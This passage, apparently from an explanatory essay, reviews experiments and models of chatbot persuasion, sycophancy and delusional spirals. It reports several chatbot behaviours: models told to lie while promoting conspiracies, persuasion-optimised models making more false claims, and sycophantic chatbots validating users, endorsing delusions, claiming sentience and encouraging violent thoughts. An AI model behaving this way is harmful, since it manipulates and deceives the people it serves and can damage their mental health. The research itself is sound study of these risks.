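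Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most treated participants therefore still leaned toward their theory. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the psychological needs behind such beliefs remained.

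The chatbot's position is 0, so the content weight is the fraction by which belief falls. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4% in the treatment group and 1.0% in the control group, which gives a weight of about 0.20. The second experiment gives 0.16. These weights are no larger than the 0.2 from Groningen, where students saw only a stranger's rating, although the students were probably less attached to their opinions. If each of the three rounds counts as a separate message, the weight per message is only about 0.07.

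The same percentages imply that participants in the first experiment started near 82 and ended near 66. If we treat these ratings as probabilities and apply Bayes' rule, the conversation lowered belief about as much as would one unfavourable survey that is correct 70% of the time.

The exact figures are provisional. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. Their corrected data, posted in September 2026, cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the accompanying abstract still gives a reduction of about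 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Later experiments tested whether the effect held under other conditions. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people and found that the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that it also appeared when people took the chatbot for a human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, extended the method to events so recent that few facts were available. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they studied 1,514 people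 soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, and found that the chatbot could counter conspiracy theories about these events while the theories were still emerging.

Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models' instructions allowed them to lie. The conversations raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, though arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

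People would behave this way if they updated on a model's evidence without taking its instructions into account. Restricting the model to true claims should therefore help, but the model could still mislead people by leaving out evidence for the other side.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so one point equals 0.02 on the scale from −1 to +1. In the average condition, people moved 9.4 points toward the model's position. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, as an averaging rule would predict because they started farther from that position.

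| Change to the model | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most, open-source models | +2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

The methods in the third and fourth rows are the most like a recommender. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The objective of this selection rule is opinion change itself. Selection made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike. Tailoring arguments to the user had an even smaller effect.

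Chatbots seem to persuade mostly through the quantity of information they provide. Across conditions, each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Quantity may also explain why conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, since the message had only 200 words and a typical conversation lasted seven turns. The experiment can't separate the effect of responding to someone from the effect of giving them more information.

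The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of features has an effect of 15.9 points and makes 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims in the average condition.

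They suspect that the inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. When they told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

Chatbots also changed voters' views of candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those Lin and colleagues consider typical of video advertisements. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people moved toward the candidate they had liked less, including Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump model. Nature Asia (2025)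 quotes the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models may have more information about one side than the other and so spread more inaccuracies in support of one of them, even when instructed to be truthful.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched 6,923 people with either a recent AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. In the experiments on British policy issues, the models shifted opinions by about 13 points relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Ordinary recruits shifted them by 4.7 points, professional fundraising canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. After further coaching, which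 showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters reached 9.7 points.

The models' advantage came from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims.

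The setting favoured the models somewhat, because debaters and canvassers normally speak, and the software stopped them from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. But the models also had a larger effect on donations. People were given a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

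### Writing assistants with a slant

A language model can also influence people who are only using it to help them write. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant, set to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

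Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about other social issues. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not remove the effect.

The anchored rule treats the message as something a person receives, but here the person and the assistant write it together. Someone who accepts half of the suggestions produces a text between their own position and the assistant's, and may then adopt it as their own view. The content weight of such a text is hard to define, since its position depends on what the writer was willing to accept. An experimenter can still compare people whose assistants had opposite slants. This comparison measures the total effect of the slant on opinion, but doesn't separate the effect of reading the suggestions from the effect of writing them down.

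### How long the shift lasts

Researchers have contacted participants again after periods of between ten days and ten months.

| Subject and persuader | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | no detectable decline |
| British policy issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates, AI models | more than 1 month | about a third |
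| British policy issues, newer AI models | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| British policy issues, human persuaders | 10 months (median) | 5% |
| Charitable donations, AI model | 4.5 months | no detectable effect |

The figure for candidates comes from a summary of Lin and colleagues' experiments. The conspiracy follow-up covers only the first experiment, and 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. If they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would be 12.7 points instead of 16.8.

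The first row may differ from the others because it concerns beliefs rather than opinions. Under Bayes' rule, the effect of evidence does not fade with time, and someone who has learned that a supposed proof of a conspiracy is false has little reason to forget it. An opinion on a policy also depends on values, party and friends, which continue to influence it after the conversation ends. But the studies also differed in their participants and prompts, so this is just one possible explanation.

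To convert a follow-up into a decay rate, suppose the effect loses the same fraction d of its remaining size each month:

effect after t months = immediate effect × (1 − d)ᵗ

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again in 2026, the effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If all of these follow-ups came after ten months and the effect shrank by a constant fraction d each month, then (1 − d)¹⁰ = 1.9/12.9 = 0.147, so d = 0.17 and the effect would halve every 3.6 months.

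At this rate, 83% of the effect should remain after one month, but only about 39% remained in the experiments with GPT-4o. Even if the true effect at ten months was only 0.4 points, the bottom of its 95% interval, a constant rate would leave 71% after one month. An effect that shrank each month to 39% of its previous size would be far too small to detect after ten months. Unless the different models and prompts explain the gap, the effect must fade quickly at first and slowly later.

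Estimating the split between the anchor weight α and the memory weight β requires the decay rate as well as the shift from a single exposure. If no further message arrives and α and β keep their proportions, the anchored rule keeps a share β/(α + β) of the shift at each step. If participants started at the midpoint of the scale on average, a shift of 12.9 points is about a quarter of the distance to full agreement, so γ is about 0.25 and α + β is about 0.75. With one step per month, if 83% of the shift remains after a month, β is about 0.62 and α is about 0.13. If 39% remains, they are about 0.29 and 0.46.

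These weights lead to very different predictions for someone who keeps having such conversations. The table shows what fraction of the distance to the chatbot's position the person eventually moves, measured right after a conversation. The weekly figures use the same decay, converted to weekly steps.

| Share retained after one month | One conversation | One every month | One every week |
|---|---|---|---|
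| 39% | 25% | 35% | 63% |
| 83% | 25% | 66% | 89% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Monthly conversations have barely more effect than the first one alone if the effect decays at the fastest rate. But if it doesn't decay at all, as the conspiracy experiment might suggest, conversations at any regular interval eventually persuade the person completely.

All these predictions assume that the tenth conversation has the same content weight as the first. If people have already heard most of the arguments by the second conversation, the real figures would be lower. The follow-ups can't test this assumption, because they measure what happens after the persuasion stops. They also can't show that an anchor caused opinions to drift back.

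Alternatively, part of the shift may never fade. If 15% of it is permanent and the rest halves about every two and a half weeks, 39% remains after one month and 15% after ten, which matches both British studies. In the anchored model, the conversation would then have moved the anchor by about 4% of the distance to the chatbot's position. Repeated conversations could add up even though most of each one's effect disappears, and after about 18 of them the anchor would have moved halfway. A follow-up at twenty months would help test this, because constant decay from the tenth month onward would leave about 2% of the effect, while a permanent shift would leave 15%, but detecting an effect that small would need a much larger sample.

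The remaining 1.9 points may also come from a few people who kept the full shift. In that case, repeated conversations would matter more if they gave the model new chances to find the argument that works on each person.

### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Most participants were survey-takers paid to discuss one assigned topic. Outside a survey, few people would spend 14 minutes (the median in the 2026 policy experiments) hearing the case for a policy they hadn't asked about. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about in real life. People who avoid such conversations may also respond to them differently.

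However, participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for an average of seven turns, even though they could leave after two and still receive their fee. Hundreds of millions of people also already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. People who bring up a subject because they want advice may listen more closely than survey participants who were assigned it. The lasting effects are also evidence that participants weren't merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since people have little reason to keep up a polite answer for ten months.

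The experiments also measure what one advocate can do without an opponent, since the control groups talked about neutral topics. In an election, both campaigns could use chatbots, and in an averaging model two equally strong advocates at +1 and −1 cancel out. The advantage would then go to the side that reaches more people or has the better chatbot. The effect of replacing a canvasser or leaflet with a chatbot is also smaller than the effect measured against a neutral chat.

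Trust could make ordinary use more influential than a single session. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the effects were larger among people who trusted generative AI more. In the 2026 experiments, people trusted AI more after hearing a model argue for a conspiracy theory. If greater trust makes the next conversation more persuasive, the content weight would rise with use instead of fading, even when the model is misleading. Neither result shows that this happens, because people who already trust AI may differ in other ways from those who come to trust it.

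A direct test would have people discuss the same subject with a chatbot repeatedly over several weeks. The 2026 policy experiments let people take part in several sessions, but each session within a study covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Ordinary chatbots also differ from the ones in these experiments because they have no fixed m(t) toward which they pull every user, unless a company or campaign has given them a position to defend. Their replies may instead depend mainly on what the user already thinks.

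## A chatbot that agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A sycophantic chatbot can leave a user certain of something false, even though it has no position of its own to defend. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen to a user who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

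### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a factual claim. In the paper's example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in reality they are safe. Let p be her belief in the false view, that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views. She voices the false one with probability p.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines. Each one independently supports the true view with probability 0.6 and the false view with probability 0.4.
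3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability 1 − σ it picks at random and reports truthfully. With probability σ, the sycophancy rate, it gives the report that most strengthens the view she has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of the view it supports, so only the difference between the number of reports for each view matters. If she starts undecided, her confidence in the false view reaches 98.9% when reports for it outnumber reports against it by 11, and 99.2% when they outnumber them by 12. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as reaching 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds.

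The chatbot comes in two versions. One can fabricate evidence, while the other must report evidence it actually drew but can choose which item. With σ = 1, the fabricating chatbot supports whatever view the user has just voiced, so its reports contain no information about vaccines. She is equally likely to become certain of either view.

### How true reports can mislead

The truthful chatbot is the more surprising case. A short calculation, which uses the paper's parameters but is not in the paper, shows why such a chatbot can mislead.

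Suppose σ = 1. If the user voices the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both items favour the truth, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she voices the true view, the chatbot supports the false one only when it has no alternative, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Together these give

P(report supports the false view) = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

For an undecided user this is 0.40, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But it rises with p and passes 0.5 at p ≈ 0.71. Above that point, her log-odds move toward error on average, even though every report is true.

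Her average probability behaves slightly differently from her log-odds. At p = 0.8, a report for the false view raises her belief in it to 0.857, and a report against it lowers her belief to 0.727. The report for the false view has a probability of 0.544, so her average belief after one report is 0.798, slightly closer to the truth. The average moves toward error only when p is above about 0.86. The log-odds are the better guide to a long conversation because each report changes them by the same amount.

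For other sycophancy rates σ, the probability of support for the false view is 0.4 − 0.24σ + 0.48σp with the truthful chatbot and 0.4(1 − σ) + σp with the fabricating one. The next table gives the turning point (the belief above which the user's log-odds move toward error) and the chance that an undecided user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false view.

| σ | Fabricating: turning point | Fabricating: ever reaches 99% | Truthful: turning point | Truthful: ever reaches 99% |
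|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 31% | 0.92 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.71 | 15% |

These chances are for a conversation of unlimited length, and stopping after 100 rounds lowers them slightly. The turning point disappears when σ is below about 0.17 for the fabricating chatbot or 0.42 for the truthful one. Below those values, the user may still reach 99% by bad luck, but further conversation would eventually bring her back down.

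### Naive and informed users

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each sycophancy rate σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. With the fabricating chatbot, they became more common as σ rose, reaching half of all conversations at σ = 1. The truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals. Both versions caused significantly more spirals than the impartial chatbot even at σ = 0.1.

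A third chatbot fabricated reports at random, regardless of what the user had said, and it caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic fabricator at every fabrication rate above zero. When all its reports are random, the user's log-odds move up and down in equal steps, and there is about a 23% chance that reports favoring the false side will outnumber the others by 12 at some point within 100 rounds. In this model, a chatbot that fabricates reports is therefore roughly twice as likely to cause a spiral if its fabrications agree with the user.

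All these users are naive, so they never suspect the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often this one behaves that way. She starts by treating every value of σ as equally likely, then estimates σ and the truth about vaccines together. If the chatbot agrees with her suspiciously often, she starts to discount its reports.

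Informing users made spirals much rarer, but not as rare as with the impartial chatbot. The fabricating chatbot caused significantly more spirals than the impartial one when σ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, users could tell that it was fabricating. The truthful chatbot caused significantly more spirals than the impartial one from σ = 0.2 upward, and it misled informed users more often than the fabricating chatbot did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective truths are harder to detect.

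A rough calculation suggests that a truthful sycophant is harder to detect than a fabricating one. An impartial chatbot confirms an undecided user's statements half the time. A fabricating sycophant with σ = 1 confirms all of them, but an impartial chatbot would give ten confirmations in a row in only about one in 1,000 conversations. A truthful sycophant confirms 74% of the statements. An impartial chatbot would confirm seven or more out of ten in 17% of conversations, so the user has little reason to become suspicious.

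A standard result about likelihood ratios limits how often the informed user can be badly misled. If she starts undecided and has the right model of her source, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply to this kind of point by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

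But the high rates in the table are all for the naive user. She is "ideal" only in how she reasons from the mistaken premise that the chatbot is impartial. Because she gives that premise a probability of 1, no amount of agreement from the chatbot can make her doubt it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's whole strategy.

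Suppose 20% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 20% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. Now 40% of defendants are incriminated, and half of those are guilty. The judge knows this, correctly puts each incriminated defendant's chance of guilt at 50%, and convicts all of the incriminated defendants.

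The judge's average belief is still 0.2, the true share of guilty defendants, because it is 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The prosecutor has only changed how often the belief reaches the threshold for action. A sycophantic chatbot can do the same to an informed user, whose belief may more often reach 99% even though she draws the correct conclusion from each report. The analogy is imperfect because the prosecutor wants convictions, whereas the chatbot does not promote one fixed view.

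### Growing certainty without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a chatbot that responds to a user's hypothesis with an example generated as if that hypothesis were true. The user mistakes this example for a new observation of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, for any number of competing hypotheses, her average belief is the same after the reply as before it.

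With the numbers above, a user at p = 0.8 voices the false view 80% of the time. The chatbot supports the false view with probability 0.6 if she voices it and 0.4 if she voices the true view, so the overall probability is 0.56. Her average belief after the reply is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.80. But each user drifts toward certainty. If the conversation goes on long enough, 80% of users who start at 0.8 become certain of the view they leaned toward, and the other 20% become certain of the opposite. The outcome would be the same if the facts were reversed. A survey of average belief would show no effect, just as a survey of the aggregator's readers could miss people who had swapped sides.

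Batista and Griffiths tested this idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and then received another example from GPT-5.1. People typically guess something too narrow, such as "increases by 2". An example like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so a valid example seems to confirm a wrong guess.

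| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confirming condition resembles the truthful sycophant, since every example satisfied the real rule. People became more confident, but few found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect, though it wasn't instructed to confirm.

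The evidence about discovery is weaker than the evidence about confidence. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples (8.4% against 14.1%) was not significant, although Batista and Griffiths had preregistered this comparison. The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. People in the random condition were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming condition), but too few left to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the puzzle is abstract and that nobody had a stake in the answer.

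### Agreeable chatbots and people's own opinions

Two larger projects used topics that people care about. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political issues. A short conversation with a chatbot told to validate people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot told to challenge them had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which is roughly the naive user's mistake.

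To separate the effects of facts and validation, their third experiment used some chatbots that supplied facts and others that only validated or disagreed with the user (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This fits a model in which evidence changes beliefs and praise does not. It also fits the finding that chatbots instructed to persuade do so mainly by supplying information. The averaging rules fit less well, because under those rules someone who hears only their own position repeated should not change their view.

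Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

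Three experiments involved 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those with the non-sycophantic one, equivalent to 0.34 on the scale from −1 to +1. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right differed by between 1.5 and 2.1 points.

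These figures compare agreement with disagreement. Without a group that received no advice, they can't show how much of the gap comes from agreement making people more certain and how much from disagreement making them less certain. The total gap is what matters to a developer choosing between the two kinds of chatbot. But the experiments by Rathje and colleagues are a better test of the model's prediction that agreement raises certainty, because they included a control group that talked about cats and dogs.

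In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the result for informed users, because those users know how the chatbot selects its replies, not just that it is a machine. Participants who thought the adviser was more objective were affected more by sycophancy, as the model would imply. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more willing to use them again, so in ordinary use people may choose the conversations that mislead them.

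These experiments lasted minutes and produced modest changes, none of them anything like a delusion. They support individual steps of the model but not its prediction about a hundred rounds.

### Reported delusional spirals

The evidence about long conversations comes from people who were harmed. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy and carried on anyway. A support organization, the Human Line Project, documented almost 300 such cases, and reporters linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

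*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the full conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, a total of 391,562 messages. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' matched each other's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

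The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone wrong, and excluded any that showed no sign of delusion. The conversations can't show how common spirals are, whether chatbots are less sycophantic with users who come to no harm, or what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. The same limits apply to a review of psychiatrists' notes, cited by Moore and colleagues, that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role.

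*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines whether user and chatbot influenced each other in such conversations. It compares a statistical model with influence in both directions to one that leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fits better, and the difference is statistically significant. But with nearly 400,000 messages even a slight influence would be significant, and the log-likelihood improves by only about 1%. A shared cause, such as a subject that leads both sides to say delusional things, could also explain the better fit.

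The same study found that the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs, which is harder to reconcile with the model of Chandra and colleagues. A chatbot that only echoed its user would endorse delusions about as often as the user voiced them. Some of the gap may come from short user messages that endorse nothing, but it still suggests that the chatbots sometimes led their users.

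### Two stable beliefs

The user in these models never forgets, so a consistently one-sided chatbot takes her all the way to certainty. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a tendency to drift back. Let L be the log-odds of the false view. If the user has no prior leaning, L changes at the rate

dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L

where sinh L = (eᴸ − e⁻ᴸ)/2. The rate r is how readily she switches between the two views without the chatbot. The gain a is the strength with which the chatbot echoes her, multiplied by her own susceptibility to flattery, so feedback vanishes if either is zero.

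When L is small, sinh L is close to L and the right-hand side is about (a − 2r)L. If a is less than 2r, she returns to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, any slight leaning grows until the second term is as large as the first, and she settles at one of two stable beliefs. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. She ends up assigning one of the two views a probability of 0.84 when a = 1.5, and 0.90 when a = 2.

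Outside evidence can bring her to the true view if it pushes her steadily toward it with more than a minimum strength. With the same r, that minimum is 0.33 at a = 1.5 and 0.90 at a = 2, so increasing the feedback by a third nearly triples the evidence needed. Once she reaches the true view, she stays there even if the evidence stops. A weaker push shifts her belief slightly and only temporarily, so a friend who argues with her a few times and gives up may not change her mind.

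In both models, a false belief sustains itself above a critical level of sycophancy, but the models differ in how much contrary evidence a user then needs to recover. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the amount grows with time spent with the chatbot, because confirming reports keep accumulating. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, a user who has settled needs no more contrary evidence after a year than after a month. Follow-ups of people who have left a spiral could help show which model is closer to the truth.

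Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a way to detect sycophancy. The user starts several separate conversations, leaning slightly toward one view in some and the opposite view in others, and checks whether the chatbot's evidence changes to match. Even the truthful sycophant would fail this test. With σ = 1, it supports the true view 84% of the time when the user voices it and 36% of the time when she voices the opposite.

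### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues describe their parameters as arbitrary but plausible. Some of the practical conclusions depend strongly on these parameters, although they report that the overall pattern does not.

One is how much truthfulness helps. The chatbot draws only two items per round, a number chosen for convenience. With more true items to choose from, it can nearly always find one that agrees with the user:

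| Items to choose from | Turning point for a truthful chatbot with σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.50 |

With ten items to choose from, the truthful chatbot is nearly as misleading as the fabricating one. A real chatbot has far more than ten facts about vaccines available, so the advantage of truthfulness is probably too large in the simulations. But each item in the model is only weak evidence. If each one supported the truth more than 71% of the time, a truthful chatbot with two to choose from could not keep a user believing something false. With ten items, the threshold is 93%. Truthful selection is therefore most dangerous when there is a lot of evidence but each piece is weak.

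The starting belief matters even more. The simulated user begins undecided, but few people are undecided about whether they live in a false universe. If she initially gives the false view a probability of 0.12, her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in it falls to about 0.06% with a fabricating sycophant, 0.08% with a truthful one and 0.10% with an impartial chatbot. Sycophancy then protects her slightly, because a sycophantic chatbot also agrees with her doubts about the false view. The model explains how a suspicion could become a conviction much better than it explains where an outlandish suspicion comes from. One possibility, based on the logs, is that the chatbot itself introduces the suspicion.

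The user in the model also has no other source of information. Suppose she received independent evidence from elsewhere, each item as reliable as the chatbot's. When she is nearly certain of the false view, a truthful sycophant with σ = 1 produces 0.28 more reports for that view than against it per round, and each outside item offsets 0.2 of a report on average. About 1.4 outside items per reply would therefore be enough to prevent a lasting delusion. With a fabricating sycophant, she would need five. The people studied by Moore and colleagues exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages with their chatbots, so few of them could have found enough outside evidence, especially if they had withdrawn from friends and family.

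However, those messages can't all have been separate evidence. The model counts every reply as a new and independent item, and a truthful chatbot needs at least 12 items that really are independent to bring an undecided user to 99%. A user who noticed that a reply repeated an earlier one should not update on it again, but repetition can be hard to notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit in which research assistants assessed chatbots' conversations, quotes a research assistant who first thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion. When they read more closely, they found elaborate language with the same content "over and over again".

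The same audit shows why one sycophancy rate can't describe chatbots in general. Its assistants described one conversation with GPT-4o as full of delusion reinforcement, while in another conversation GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses. Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and others (2025), who measured rates of 50% to 70% across several models. Batista and Griffiths report from the same work that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. If σ were 0.147 rather than 0.6, it would be below the critical level for both kinds of chatbot. Neither figure measures σ directly, since both come from tests of how models respond to disagreement over medical and mathematical questions, not from conversations in which a user gradually convinces herself of something.

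## Language models that learn from the people they influence

Language models and people can influence each other across a whole population, though more slowly than when a chatbot echoes one user within a conversation. People pick up a view from a model and write it down, developers train the next model on that writing, and that model presents the view to more people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could end in lock-in, where a population becomes so confident of a false belief that contrary evidence can hardly change it.

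### Three rounds of double counting

Suppose two residents are undecided about whether the bus lane has shortened commutes, and each then reads a different survey. The surveys are independent, each is correct 70% of the time, and both indicate that the lane has shortened commutes. Each resident now gives this a probability of 0.70, whereas someone who had read both surveys would give it 0.84.

A chatbot now learns from both residents and adds up their evidence. Each resident asks it about the bus lane, treats the answer as fresh evidence and adds it to her own survey. The chatbot then learns from their new beliefs, and the process repeats.

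| Round | Surveys' worth of evidence in the chatbot's answer | Surveys' worth each resident thinks she has | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 0.999997 |

In the first round, each resident counts her own survey twice, once directly and once through the chatbot. The chatbot then adds the two inflated beliefs as if they were independent, so the error grows every round, even though nobody has lied and there are still only two surveys. If the claim is false, both surveys will still be favourable 9% of the time, and in those cases the residents will be just as certain that it is true.

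Discounting the chatbot's answer can prevent this. If each resident counted its evidence at a quarter of face value, her total would rise to 1.5 surveys, then 1.75, and settle at 2, the correct total. But she could choose the right discount only if she knew how the chatbot got its evidence.

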